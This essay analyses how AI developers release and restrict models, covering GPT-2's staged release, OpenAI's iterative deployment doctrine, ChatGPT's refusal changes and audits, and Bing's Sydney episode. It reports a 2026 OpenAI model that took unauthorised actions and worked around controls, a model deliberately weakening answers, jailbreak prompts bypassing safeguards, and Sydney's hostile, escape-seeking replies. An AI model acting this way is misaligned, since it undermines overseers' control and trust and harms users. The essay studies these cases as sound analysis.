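Many academic researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected it of doing so for publicity. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI gave selected news outlets limited access to a demonstration while it kept the full model from researchers. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, recorded complaints that OpenAI was promoting itself, as well as an overblown reaction in the press, with articles about "dangerous" technology. The February announcement also included a recruitment notice.

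A wish for publicity would explain the February announcement, but it is a poor explanation for the detection datasets and legal agreements with universities that followed. OpenAI already had headlines by the end of that month, and such work attracts few more. OpenAI may also have wanted the attention. Criticism may have pushed it to define the stages it had left out in February, and the published documents cannot rule this out.

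The other main objection was that withholding a model achieves little if others can rebuild it. OpenAI had conceded in its announcement that some researchers could, but argued that the delay would limit how many organisations did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. Yet OpenAI said that nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, had adopted a similar staged approach, as had a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. The delay therefore seems to have gained between six and nine months, partly because others chose to cooperate.

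Commentators outside OpenAI disagreed about whether it should release the full model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an essay published the day after the announcement on the website of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made a case for release. It took that side because the case had received little thoughtful attention, and did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have published the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company. It answered the objection that Photoshop had already made fakes possible by arguing that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media as a source of truth.

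### Opening a model and tightening a chatbot

Every step in the GPT-2 release widened access. OpenAI could not impose restrictions on people who had already downloaded the weights, so its only real control was over whether to publish the next model size.

GPT-2 is useful here mainly because it left records of a planned release. A company that hosts its model has less reason to produce such records, because it can launch before deciding on a limit and impose one later, whereas a company about to publish weights has to decide beforehand. Some hosted models have still come out in planned stages, including Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

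The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, draws the same distinction between open and closed iterative deployment. He argues that a developer can responsibly go much faster with a closed model because it has better options if something goes wrong. He also writes that iterative deployment is meant to test whether a model is harmless while its developer can still turn it off, and that this happened with GPT-2. He is only partly right about GPT-2, because OpenAI could have cancelled the sizes it had not yet released but could not have turned off the ones it had published.

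### Iterative deployment becomes a doctrine

In June 2020, OpenAI moved to a form of release that it could reverse, offering developers and researchers access to its models through an API. About two years later, it concluded that misuse had often taken different forms from those it had feared most, and that deployment had taught it things that research alone could not have.

The central argument for iterative deployment is that if a company cannot predict how people will misuse a model, it has to let some of them use it to find out. The GPT-2 release gives this argument some support because the large amounts of synthetic propaganda that OpenAI had worried about did not appear during the nine months of staged release. But when OpenAI published its lessons in 2022, it was assessing its own policy while also selling access to the API. OpenAI would have needed to compare deployment with research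 alone to show that research could not have found the same problems.

By the time it launched ChatGPT as a research preview in November 2022, OpenAI was treating public use as a normal source of information about safety. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025, gave the doctrine a theoretical basis. The statement concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work at least as well as people can. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden break. On that view, a company can learn little about the decisive system from earlier ones, and can at most practise by treating today's models with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2 this way. It now expected progress to be continuous, which meant that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from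 how the current one is used, and that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

The statement's wording about GPT-2 seems to have changed soon after publication. thezvi quoted it as describing "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" and saying that OpenAI "didn't release the model". The later text refers to "outsized caution" and says that OpenAI "initially" didn't release the model. Nolan was already quoting "outsized" on 7 March 2025. If OpenAI made these edits, adding "initially" corrected an error, because OpenAI eventually released the whole model.

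### Two insiders' versions of the same event

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI before leaving, denied that any part of the company's cautious release of GPT-2 had rested on thinking that AGI would arrive discontinuously. He wrote on X that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared what it learned at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution.

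Both sides can claim inside knowledge, and both have an interest in the answer. Brundage signed the February 2019 announcement and is listed first on the May update, so he knows what the discussions were like, but he is also defending his own work. OpenAI in 2025 was defending a policy of releasing models more readily, and describing its earlier caution as the product of a mistaken theory helped its case. Both were also recalling decisions made six years earlier. The documents from 2019 are better evidence than either recollection, and both claims can be checked against them.

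The first claim is that OpenAI was too cautious for what GPT-2 could do. The caution looks excessive now because little harm came to light, but the public did not have the full model during the nine months in which OpenAI looked for misuse and found no strong evidence of it. The lack of misuse is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. thezvi makes the related point that the worries look silly only in hindsight.

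The record mostly supports Brundage on the motive. The February announcement is about fake news, impersonation and spam, and it does not mention a sudden leap to AGI. OpenAI did, in a sense, describe the release as practice. It called GPT-2 an experiment in how to publish responsibly, and in November it hoped the example would help developers of more powerful models. But OpenAI seems to have been practising for a gradual change. It wrote in February that it expected such concerns to grow over time, and in August that the problems of large models would grow too.

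But Brundage goes too far in calling the release entirely consistent with the later doctrine. OpenAI had announced no further steps when it took the first one. Between steps, it learned largely from universities that had private access to the unreleased models, and observation of public use was one source among several. Under the later doctrine, OpenAI learns much of what it does from ordinary users of a commercial product. Both approaches involve releasing in stages and learning at each stage, but OpenAI did much more study before each step with GPT-2.

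Brundage's "none of it" also cannot settle what everyone at OpenAI believed. Seven people signed the February announcement, including three who later co-founded Anthropic. Some may privately have thought that AGI would come suddenly, and a later recollection by one of them could show this. For now, the 2025 statement attributes a motive to the company that does not appear in its own explanations from 2019. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

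Brundage objected to the revised history because he thought OpenAI's statement set up a burden of proof under which people who want to hold a model back need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it a company should "just keep shipping". Others who spoke to Nolan criticised iterative deployment itself. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that it works best with frequent releases that differ only slightly, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, said that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful behaviour before the developer has fully dealt with it. OpenAI's statement does allow for exceptions. The company said it might limit access to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had developed, if a model's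 risks became unacceptable even relative to its benefits.

### The pause of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company restricted a model it had not yet released to the public. OpenAI had built the model to work alone on difficult problems for very long periods, and had given a limited number of staff monitored access. In use, the model sometimes took unauthorised actions and worked around controls meant to prevent them. OpenAI's tests had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access.

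OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. It judged the missed actions to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and said that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

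This was responsive patching within a cautious rollout. OpenAI could stop quickly because it had planned to limit and monitor the model's use, but by its own account it had not foreseen these failures. The new safeguards were deliberately conservative at first, and OpenAI later adjusted them to interrupt less, which is consistent with a response to an unexpected problem. The account comes entirely from OpenAI, which published it after restoring access and gave no figures for the replay.

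OpenAI concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". This has some merit, because the company found the problem while few people had access, and it stopped. thezvi had argued that iterative deployment is worthwhile only if a developer uses it partly to work out when to stop, and OpenAI did so here, at least for a time. But the limits on access did not prevent one unauthorised action from having effects outside the company, which were apparently harmless but which OpenAI could not fully reverse.

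But it is hard to see what result would have counted against the doctrine. When the trial went badly, OpenAI said that deployment had revealed what tests had missed. If the trial had passed without incident, it could have said that careful deployment had confirmed that the model was safe. Because OpenAI could have cited either result as support, the result gives others no reason to believe the doctrine.

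The doctrine combines claims of different strength. OpenAI is almost certainly right that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and a single surprise is enough to confirm it. But this does not show that deployment was the only or best way to find these particular failures. OpenAI said that tests designed for models that work in short bursts may miss what a persistent model does over a long session. Longer tests in a sealed environment might have found some of the same problems before any staff used the model. Outside researchers could check this by running such tests on the original version and comparing the results with what OpenAI found in use. If the tests found most of the failures, the lesson would differ from the one OpenAI drew, because the episode would show that OpenAI had tested too little.

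Events could contradict the stronger claim that releasing a model early and correcting it does less harm than waiting. A limited trial might cause serious damage that nobody could undo, or a failure might recur after the company said it had learned from it. Successive models might also come to differ so much that lessons from one no longer applied to the next, as Trager feared. For criteria on when to deploy, OpenAI's 2025 statement cites the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Such criteria can keep a particular model off the market, but a company could apply them for years without asking whether its general approach was working. To test the approach itself, OpenAI would have to say before a trial which results would make it test longer and deploy later next time.

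## ChatGPT's first year: limits set from user feedback, and attempts to measure them

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and that day asked users to report what it got wrong. The launch is the best-documented example of a developer using user feedback to find a model's faults, but there is much less documentation of which restrictions resulted from those reports.

### What OpenAI wrote at launch

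In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a free research preview, introduced "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses". It admitted the chatbot would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias. OpenAI used a separate filter to warn about or block some unsafe content, but expected it to miss some harmful text and block some harmless text "for now". The company planned regular updates to the model and hoped users would report problems it did not yet know about.

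OpenAI asked users to report both harmless content that its filter blocked and harmful content that it missed, so the reports could support loosening the limits as well as tightening them. It was most interested in harm that could arise when users weren't trying to provoke it.

To encourage reports, the company ran a competition. Under the official rules, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), entries opened on launch day and closed on 31 December. Three OpenAI employees would judge them in January, and up to twenty people would each win $500 in API credits. The judges would give equal weight to what an entry revealed about risks in ordinary use, how novel it was, and whether it suggested new ways to gather feedback from more people. If entries tied, the one with the higher score for risks in ordinary use would win.

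The contest is better evidence that OpenAI intended to learn than the post's paragraph on iterative deployment, which could have accompanied any launch. OpenAI had to write the contest rules before ChatGPT went public. They set out a task for named roles, criteria and a small budget of at most $10,000 in credits. The rules did not require OpenAI to publish the entries, so outsiders cannot trace a later restriction to a particular report.

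Neither document names a restriction that OpenAI intended to add, or a number of complaints that would trigger one. ChatGPT already had some limits at release. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported that it declined to answer questions about people and current events, citing its lack of internet access. Popular Science's *OpenAI’s new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes* found it "pretty good at avoiding controversy", though users could manipulate it into giving dangerous answers. OpenAI had therefore knowingly left gaps in the limits it set.

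### What the builders said afterwards

Three months later, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who had made ChatGPT for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an article in MIT Technology Review. All four said they were surprised, mostly by the chatbot's popularity rather than its faults, so this is little evidence of responsive patching.

Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said that many of the failures people found were ways of talking ChatGPT out of its refusals, and that the company had not "completely missed" this problem. Jan Leike, who led the team working on making AI do what its users want, also said OpenAI had known about such methods before release. Agarwal thought ChatGPT's popularity had made known problems urgent.

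John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, admitted that he had underestimated how much people would test ChatGPT's politics and care about the results. He thought OpenAI could have made better decisions when collecting its training data, and said it was working on the issue. Any restriction on political answers resulting from this work would be closer to responsive patching than to probing.

The interviews also describe how OpenAI decided the chatbot was ready. Staff and outside groups tried to break it, and trusted users tested early versions for a few months. The unwanted answers they found were ones that GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, already gave. Schulman said the team thought it could release ChatGPT if it was more factual and safer than the models already available, and "limited evaluations" suggested that it was. As with GPT-2, OpenAI was comparing the new product with the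 last one. It judged the limits good enough and expected to find out where they failed, rather than loosening them to see what would happen.

Agarwal said that after launch, staff assessed each of the worst examples users had found and discussed how to fix it. According to Leike, some examples had gone viral on Twitter, while others came from people who contacted the company quietly. Staff added prompts that got round the refusals to the data for training and testing later models. OpenAI also set one chatbot to attack another and trained on the attacks that worked.

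OpenAI therefore collected feedback partly through publicity, and a restriction that followed a viral post could still be part of a planned learning process. Leike described the approach as watching how people used the system "and then reacting to that", because nobody could foresee every problem.

The four employees had reasons to present ChatGPT's failures as expected, since they still worked at the company and the product was a worldwide success. But they also said unflattering things, such as Schulman's remark about politics and Leike's that ChatGPT "fails a lot". Their description of the launch also matches Altman's announcement that day, quoted in Willison (2025), in which he called ChatGPT an "early demo" and "very much a research release".

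Other accounts add a commercial motive. A newspaper report summarised in February by Willison (2023) said that OpenAI had released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. An anniversary article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* says Altman wanted to beat a competitor to market and to see how ordinary people might use the technology. These aims are compatible. Fear of a competitor would explain why OpenAI released an unfinished product in November, but not why it ran the feedback contest.

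It is less clear how well OpenAI had prepared to learn from the release. According to a November 2023 account quoted by Willison, many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise that ChatGPT had launched. OpenAI would presumably have told them if it had released ChatGPT chiefly to study its risks. The same account describes a staff betting pool on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

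The bets suggest that staff expected something closer to a trial than a mass-market product. By early 2023, according to the report that Willison summarised, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users. The wish to learn could explain a release on the scale staff expected, but it explains less well why ChatgPT stayed open to everyone after use had exceeded all their guesses.

Probing nonetheless best describes how OpenAI launched ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged the gaps in advance, asked for reports and had staff working through them within weeks. For most restrictions added in the following months, the public record does not show whether a user's report, a viral post or earlier plans came first.

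### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known attempt to measure the changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a study by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of two models behind ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4, all of which OpenAI offered through its API. The researchers wrote 100 sensitive questions that a chatbot is not supposed to answer directly, put them to all four versions and labelled every response by hand.

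They also repeated the questions inside a popular prompt designed to get round safeguards, and gave the models 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. The table gives the share of questions each version answered, using figures from the October 2023 revision of the paper.

| Questions | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, asked plainly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
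| Sensitive, with the prompt against safeguards | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Opinion polls | 97.6% | 22.1% | Almost all | Almost all |

GPT-4 became more restrictive on all three tests and gave less explanation when it refused. In March it might give a paragraph of reasons, whereas in June it gave a single sentence of apology. The average response to a sensitive question shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, so users had even less information about why it had refused.

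GPT-3.5 answered slightly more of the plain questions than before, a net increase of six out of 100 that could partly be chance. But it clearly did not become stricter in the same way, which counts against the idea that OpenAI applied one new policy to all its models that spring.

The study covers only two points in time. GPT-4 answered 21 questions in March and five in June, but the cause might have been a decision made in any of the weeks between, or one made before March that took months to carry out. A reader therefore cannot match the change to a particular news story or wave of complaints.

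### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that the researchers had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. A model acquires its abilities in pre-training, which takes months for the largest models and which developers never repeat. Developers regularly fine-tune the model afterwards, which is much cheaper and shapes how it responds. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected a model's abilities to stay much the same while its behaviour varied.

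Their main example was a test of whether the models could recognise prime numbers. In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers instead and found that GPT-4 had mostly guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. Because the original test contained only primes, this change looked like a large drop in ability, although GPT-4 had not been doing the arithmetic in either month.

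Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The choice of composites probably explains much of their disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where roughly four in five composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a prime factor below 30. The March model could have recognised composites with small factors and guessed "prime" for the rest, which would fit both results.

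The objection does not change the finding that GPT-4 refused more often in June, because a refusal is a behaviour. It does change the interpretation, because the model had not lost the ability to answer. The June version still answered 31% of the sensitive questions when the researchers put them inside the prompt designed to bypass its safeguards, compared with 5% when they asked them directly.

Neither side's findings establish OpenAI's motive. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a "stronger safety layer" to GPT-4, but this is a guess about how OpenAI changed the model, and such a layer would be consistent with any of the three accounts of why.

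The interviews suggest a motive for some of the changes, but the evidence is mixed. Leike had said in March that training on attacks should make the safeguards much harder to get round. GPT-4 became more resistant, but GPT-3.5, the model he was discussing, barely changed. Schulman had said that OpenAI was working on ChatGPT's politics, which might explain why GPT-4 stopped answering opinion polls, though GPT-3.5 kept answering nearly all of them.

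Some of the refusals may also have been a side effect of GPT-4 becoming much worse at following simple instructions over the same period. When the researchers told it not to use "sorry" or "as an AI model" when answering sensitive questions, it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. The poll questions came with an instruction to pick the best single option, and a model that had become less reliable at following instructions might decline to pick one even if nobody at OpenAI had decided that it should withhold its opinions.

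Some users suspected that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save computing costs. OpenAI denied it, and Zaharia confirmed that the study did not suggest this. Willison, who doubted that the model was getting worse, thought the biggest issue might be the lack of release notes. With dated notes on what each update was meant to change, researchers could at least have compared OpenAI's stated intentions with the results.

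### Audits that repeat the same questions

A longitudinal audit asks a chatbot the same questions at regular intervals, so researchers can date changes more closely. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, AI Watchman. The researchers chose 421 social and political topics, most of them from the research agenda of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages about them. They fixed the version of each page so that later edits could not affect the results.

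The system prompts each model to repeat a page and counts the refusals. In summer 2025, it tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot every two weeks. It also ran the pages through OpenAI's separate moderation filter every week. Few people ask a chatbot to repeat encyclopaedia pages, so the refusal rates do not show how often ordinary users are refused, but they can show when a model's limits change.

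GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages in September, and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Dai and colleagues take this as confirming OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less. This is the audit's clearest link between a dated change and an announced reason, though the change loosened restrictions and came with a new model.

Even this link is weaker than it looks, because page length was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. If those shares hold for September, the two models refused pages for other reasons at almost the same rate, about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. Length may not always have been the real reason, however. GPT-4.1 declined a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, citing its length, although it had repeated longer pages more than 380 times.

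The audit also recorded two increases in refusals that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the moderation filter showed no such rise. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. These percentages are based on very few pages, and the rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion came from only two pages.

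To check that the abortion result was not due to chance, Dai and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on several pages another 100 times each. It explicitly refused to repeat the page "Abortion" in 88 runs and avoided repeating it in the other 12. It never refused the control page, which was about skilled workers. GPT-4.1 had complied with the abortion page in an earlier round, which would be very unlikely if it had always been this unwilling to repeat it, so the change was probably real.

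The reruns also showed that asking only once per round can miss refusals. GPT-4.1 refused a page on anti-abortion movements in 75 of 100 attempts, although the regular audit had not recorded a refusal. Over the whole period, it repeated 5.55% of the pages on some attempts and refused them on others, a larger share than it refused in a typical round.

Both increases coincided with public events. Ceasefire negotiations over Gaza were in the news in late August, and Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication on 3 September. Dai and colleagues write that they "can only speculate" about a connection. An auditor who notices a jump and then searches the news for a cause will usually find one, because most social issues are in the news most weeks. If each of the audit's 52 categories had a 1% chance of jumping at random in any round, the chance of at least one false alarm per round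 would be about 41%.

More recent work has mostly compared different models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight releases in two phases and found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less than their predecessors, while a newer model in the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused slightly more. Comparing successive models does not show whether a company restricted any of them after release. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) examined refusals to criticise governments and raised concerns about differences between models and between countries. Neither study links a restriction with a known date to a public incident.

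### What an audit would need to separate the accounts

An audit has to be running before an incident, because researchers cannot go back and query a chatbot as it was then. Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes this argument for monitoring political answers and recommends querying the models daily or weekly. Daily queries would be better for studying why developers impose restrictions. AI Watchman took about ten days to complete a round and dated every answer by the end of its batch, so its data could not show whether a restriction was imposed two days after a scandal or was already in place when the scandal broke.

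The auditor should ask each question several times a day. If a model refuses a page three times out of four, asking once will miss the refusal a quarter of the time, but asking three times will miss it only about one time in 64.

*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, includes a simple measure of change between versions. It is the probability that a request leads to a different type of outcome, such as a refusal instead of an answer:

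D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

where x is a request and g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces. This counts changes in both directions, which a comparison of averages can hide. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's direct answers fell from 21 to five out of 100, so at least 16 questions changed outcome. If the five questions it answered in June were all ones it had refused in March, 26 did. The measure misses changes within an answer, so it would not have detected the deliberately weakened responses that Claude Fable 5 gave to some requests in 2026.

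The audit also needs a comparison model whose weights stay the same, such as one downloaded to the auditor's own computer. If that model also appeared to refuse more, the auditor would know that something had gone wrong with the questions or the counting. Dai and colleagues changed their method on 15 August 2025, when they began shortening pages that a model had declined as too long. This change may account for some of the fall in refusals on their ChatGPT chart, which switches from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 that month.

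Finally, the auditor needs a dated record of publicity, compiled without looking at the refusals. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of the main Reddit forum about the chatbot, could be a starting point. It sorts posts by subject, including attempts to get round safeguards and perceived drops in quality, and provides a timeline of changes to ChatGPT. But users also complain about restrictions after they appear, so a complaint can count as a possible cause only if it is about the original problem and was made before the restriction.

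Even then, patching and probing would be hard to tell apart at a company that treats viral posts as feedback, as OpenAI did. An auditor could help distinguish them by collecting 40 similar, minor faults that nobody has publicised, reporting a random 20 to the company privately and keeping quiet about the rest. If the company fixed the reported faults sooner than the others, private feedback would be having an effect. If it fixed neither group but quickly corrected comparable faults that had gone viral, publicity would be the more likely cause.

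## Bing Chat in February 2023

On 7 February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, using a newer OpenAI model. Ten days later, Microsoft restricted the length of conversations. Only days before the restriction, newspapers had printed conversations that embarrassed the company. Microsoft announced the restriction in a public post, which makes it much easier to date than the restrictions on ChatGPT in its first year.

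### Ten days from launch to limit

Microsoft let people into the preview from a waiting list, and testers in more than 169 countries had access within about a week. Some of them published conversations in which the chatbot turned hostile. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) recounted an exchange from the Washington Post in which the chatbot claimed to feel "betrayed and angry" after the user turned out to be a journalist.

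Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* post of 15 February, subtitled "Learning from our first week", was mostly positive. The company reported that 71% of testers had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. It also acknowledged that Bing could become repetitive in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. Microsoft suspected that very long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It expected most users never to see the tone problem because it took a lot of prompting to produce. The company was considering a tool for restarting a conversation and finer control over the chatbot's style, but it did not mention a limit on session length.

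The 71% figure is weak evidence of how the chatbot behaved in long conversations, because Microsoft gave it as a rating of the AI-powered answers in general and discussed chat separately. A tester who liked a short summary of search results would have raised the figure, even if the chatbot treated someone else badly late in a long conversation.

On 16 February the New York Times published a conversation between the chatbot and its technology columnist, Kevin Roose. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the chatbot told Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine and that it loved him. The chatbot also claimed that he was "not happily married". By early the next morning the Times had reported that Microsoft was considering limits on conversation length.

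On 17 February 2023, Microsoft announced a limit of five chat turns per session and 50 per day in a *The new Bing & Edge* post subtitled "Updates to Chat". A turn was one question and its reply. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the context, meaning the earlier messages the model uses when it replies. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

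Mollman reported that the chatbot also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney, replying that it preferred not to continue the conversation. Microsoft did not mention this change in its post about the cap.

The following Tuesday, 21 February, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. In its *The new Bing and Edge* post on the increase, it said it planned to allow 100 turns a day soon and then stop counting ordinary searches towards the total. It was also about to test a setting that let users choose between precise, balanced and creative replies, much like the control it had been considering on 15 February. (Both the post and Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* put the two changes five days apart, but they were four days apart.) Microsoft was still limiting turns per session in April.

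### How much the cap cut off

The 1% figure understates the cap's effect because it covers only conversations of 50 or more messages, while the cap took effect after five turns. A Microsoft spokesperson told Prakash that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, which leaves about 10% with 15 or more. Fifteen messages make more than seven turns if Microsoft counted both sides' messages, and 15 turns if it counted only the user's, so either way the cap would have cut short at least one conversation in ten.

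The cap was also stricter than Microsoft's description of the problem required, which is consistent with the company having been caught by surprise. Two days earlier, it had said that trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions, three times the new limit.

The daily limit is harder to explain, because the context was cleared between sessions and a user's tenth short conversation of the day should have confused the model no more than the first. A daily limit gives people fewer chances to provoke the chatbot and reduces computing costs, but Microsoft gave no separate reason for it. Microsoft also counted ordinary searches towards the chat limit, which served neither the stated purpose nor the users and suggests that the company designed the limit in a hurry.

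When Microsoft first raised the cap, to six turns, it said that many users wanted longer chats back. It did not claim to have fixed the model, and said it was still working out how to restore long chats responsibly. Six turns was still well below the 15 questions at which it had noticed trouble, so this concession to users carried little risk. Microsoft departed from the usual pattern of responsive patching by beginning to loosen the cap before it announced a better repair.

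### The complaint of November 2022

In its post of 21 February, Microsoft defended both the preview and the cap. It wrote that its internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions, and that it was testing Bing in the open to find such unusual uses. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, had told Roose much the same about his conversation with Bing: "These are things that would be impossible to discover in the lab."

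By then, people had found a complaint about a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. A user in India named Deepa Gupta had posted it on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch. The chatbot had become rude after Gupta compared it unfavourably with Sophia, a humanoid robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply, in which the chatbot rejected feedback, claiming to be "perfect and superior".

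In the same thread, a second user who claimed to have had access from December to early January reported replies similar to those Gupta described, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*. According to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*, one forum user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered seemed not to know what product they were discussing.

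Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment when he asked about them. But anyone inventing them in November would have had to guess both the code name and the manner of a chatbot that the public first saw in February. Microsoft also confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. The thread is therefore good evidence that the behaviour existed at least eleven weeks before the preview.

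Gupta's complaint contradicts Microsoft's defence less directly than critics assumed. Gupta was an ordinary user, so the complaint does not show that the company's internal testers had seen the problem or would have. If anything, it supports the claim that outsiders find such failures. But outsiders had already found this one before the February preview, which gave Microsoft an earlier opportunity to learn from it. The company either did not notice or failed to prevent it from happening again.

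The thread also does not mention the length of conversations, which was Microsoft's reason for limiting sessions to five turns. Gupta's complaint is about hostility. An employee who had read it carefully might have concluded that the chatbot reacted badly to criticism, but would have had no obvious reason to cap sessions.

Scott's claim about the laboratory is too strong, because software can play the part of the user in tests. Suppose one long conversation in 1,000 turns hostile. Testers who hold 100 long conversations have only a 10% chance of seeing it happen, and they need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. A large preview will produce that many quickly, while holding them in a laboratory is a lot of work for people. By April, Microsoft was describing a system in which software played the user instead.

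### Did Microsoft know?

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, made the company's most direct denial. He wrote on Twitter, "Sydney was running in several markets for a year with no one complaining," and said that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". A reader who quoted the tweet in a comment on AI researcher Gary Marcus's newsletter included an opening phrase in which Parakhin called the problem "a genuine surprise". Semafor reported that Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

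Parakhin's first statement was wrong, but it may have been sincere. Senior executives do not generally read support forums, and the representative's confusion suggests that nobody had arranged for complaints about Sydney to reach the people building it. Parakhin also had little to gain by claiming ignorance of something anybody could look up. His correction is more credible because it made his own team look careless.

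Even if Sydney had gone a year without complaints, that would have been weak evidence of safety, because the name covered more than one system. A spokesperson told the Verge that Microsoft had begun testing the feature in India in late 2020 with earlier models. The company told Futurism only that testing began "more than a year ago". Microsoft dates its first analyses of GPT-4, the model behind the new Bing, to the late summer of 2022. Most of Parakhin's year without complaints must therefore have involved older models, and the known complaints begin in November, after Microsoft had access to GPT-4. Nobody has publicly established which model answered Gupta.

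Microsoft may also have known about the hostility and thought it had dealt with it. The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* reported that the company had spent months adjusting its chatbot models to fix seemingly aggressive or disturbing replies that dated back to November. This is hard to reconcile with Parakhin's tweet if both describe the same people. But Microsoft is large enough that engineers could have been correcting the chatbot's tone without their head of division knowing what had prompted the work.

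Other statements also fit this reading. Microsoft said that insights from the Indian tests had informed its work on the new Bing. On a podcast that February, Scott described the failure of Tay, Microsoft's short-lived 2016 chatbot, as a "catalyzing event" from which the company had learned to solve such problems before trying again. People who have worked on a known fault for months, and see it less and less often, can easily believe they have fixed it. But the remark about insights is so general that it would be true even if Microsoft had learned only which search results people in India clicked on.

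The Decoder took the harshest view, that Microsoft knew about the flaws and launched anyway because it wanted a larger share of the search market. It quoted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who hoped the new Bing would make Google respond and wanted people to know "that we made them dance". Marcus at first thought the November thread was a hoax, because he found it too embarrassing that a company so proud of its responsible approach might have known about the flaws and "powered through".

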